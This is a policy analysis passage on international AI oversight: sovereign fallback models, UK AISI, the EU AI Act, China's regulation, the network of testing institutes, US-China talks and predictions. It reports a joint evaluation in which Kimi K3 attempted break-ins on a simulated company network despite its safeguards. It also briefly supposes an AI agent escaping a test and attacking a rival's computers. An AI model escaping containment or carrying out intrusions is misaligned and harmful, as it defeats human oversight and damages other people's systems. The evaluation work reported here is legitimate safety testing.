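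They do not recommend trying to match the leading developers. Training a single large frontier model will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and the cost has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. A national facility for running existing models would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. The minimum hardware is cheaper still. The developer of the Chinese model Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 of them would cost roughly

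64 × $30,000 to $50,000 ≈ $2 million to $3 million.

That would serve one ministry's security team rather than a whole country, but even a small fallback would have been useful in June.

An obvious objection is that relying on foreign AI costs less than duplicating it. Access to Fable 5 began to return in less than three weeks, and it would not make sense for a government to spend billions to avoid such a short interruption. Many national projects would not end the dependence anyway. In one index, about 70% have a foreign partner, usually American, and nearly all rely on imported chips.

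This reply is convincing about training frontier models but less so about stored open models, which cost little and cannot be switched off from abroad. Customers who rely on stored models will often choose Chinese ones, as CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* warns, and those may contain hidden behaviour or have weak safeguards.

The GPS case also suggests that allies are more likely to get guarantees when they have an alternative, because without one they have little to bargain with. In 2004, after Europe had committed to building Galileo, the United States signed an agreement with the European Union to make GPS and Galileo compatible.

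### Oversight in Britain, the European Union and China

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute (AISI) and shifted its focus away from bias and towards crime and national security. The institute is a civilian testing body with a security mandate. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the two bodies issued the announcement *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) with the Cabinet Office.

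AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities but point out that it relies on developers' goodwill. In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the missing power among ten gaps in British oversight in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The other gaps include the lack of a power to stop a dangerous model and the lack of a duty to report incidents.

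The European Union's AI Act instead gives a civilian AI Office inside the European Commission authority over general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92, the office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Because this threshold is public, a developer can work out in advance whether it will face the extra duties, which it cannot do with the NSA's classified benchmark. However, the threshold measures the amount of computation used in training, not how dangerous the model is. RUSI also reports that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator.

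The EU AI Act excludes AI used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security remains the responsibility of member states. The act applies when a Paris bank uses a model to screen loan applicants, but not when French intelligence commissions its own tool to choose surveillance targets. The EU's AI Office can still examine whether a model on general sale would help hackers, a task that American policy assigns to the NSA.

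China never separated consumer protection from national security. Its main regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, polices online speech, personal data and network security. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Compliance Week observes that China could extend this published system to frontier models with only a few additions. The agency gives Chinese users some protection against misuse of their data, but it also censors what chatbots can tell them.

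### The network of AI institutes

The AI testing institutes formed an international network in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Two months earlier, Belfield (2024) had suggested in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the network could grow into an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Under this proposal, countries that passed inspection would get access to advanced chips.

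The network became less ambitious instead. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members dropped "safety" from its name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States remained a member, and in February CAISI (2026) promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

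All ten members were still in the network in 2026, when they met in Seoul and completed their first joint guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities. Canada's institute separately argued for publishing as much as possible about evaluations while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon. This work is useful because two governments cannot agree that a model is dangerous if their tests measure different things. But the network does not inspect companies or decide which models they may release.

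### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

The best evidence that technical cooperation survived the June dispute is the British and American institutes' assessment of Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The institutes published their results on July 23, before the weights were available.

Besides the browser flaws described earlier, the testers used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. Breaking through it takes 32 steps and would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. CAISI (2026) reports these results:

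| | Average progress | Complete break-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Step 17 of 32 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| Most capable closed models | Step 28.5 of 32 | 6 or 7 in 10 attempts |
| GLM-5.2, an earlier Chinese open-weight model | Step 11 of 32 | Not reported |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, though the testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The network had no defenders, so the results show that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected company once given initial access, but not that it could break into a well-defended one.

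This cooperation was politically easy because both governments wanted to know about a Chinese model and no American company's secrets were at risk. The same two institutes had published joint reports on American models in late 2024. Allies in a dispute seem to find it easier to keep sharing tests of a rival's product than tests of their own.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China agreed at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who thought the talks would help Washington understand Chinese advances and weaknesses. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

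Later that month the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost the same except that the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The two sides' different priorities matter more than this difference in wording. A participant in unofficial talks wrote in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that the Chinese side focused mainly on existing problems such as American chip restrictions, model registration and content rules.

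In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The two leaders did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

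Rivals can cooperate on accidents while withholding technology from each other. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963, when CoCom was still restricting sales to the Soviet bloc. A similar channel for AI incidents could be useful, for example if an AI agent escaped from a test in one country and attacked computers in a rival country. Each government would have to believe that the other's warnings were genuine, but neither would have to share its best models or trust the other's intentions.

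### Predictions

The precedents suggest that governments will share tests and warnings more readily than they accept limits on their own decisions.

| Prediction | Main reason | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar will not add general-purpose AI models or their weights to its lists by the end of 2028 | Consensus is slow, and Russia has a veto | An agreed control on either |
| The United States will not sign a binding promise to consult allies before cutting off a frontier model by the end of 2027 | It can withhold closed models alone, and allies have few alternatives to bargain with | A signed agreement with that duty |
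| No American ally will have a domestically trained model equal to the best American ones by the end of 2028 | Training costs and reliance on imported chips | Comparable scores in tests by the British or American institute |
| The network of institutes will still exist at the end of 2027, without power to inspect developers | Members have kept cooperating on methods while avoiding common rules | The network's closure, or an agreement giving it that power |
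| The United States and China will still have an incident channel at the end of 2027, but no agreed limit on model capabilities | Warnings cost each side less than restrictions | The channel's closure, or an agreed limit |

The second prediction is the least certain. If another cut-off came soon and lasted longer, allies would put much more money into alternatives, and American AI companies afraid of losing foreign customers might ask Washington for the guarantee themselves.
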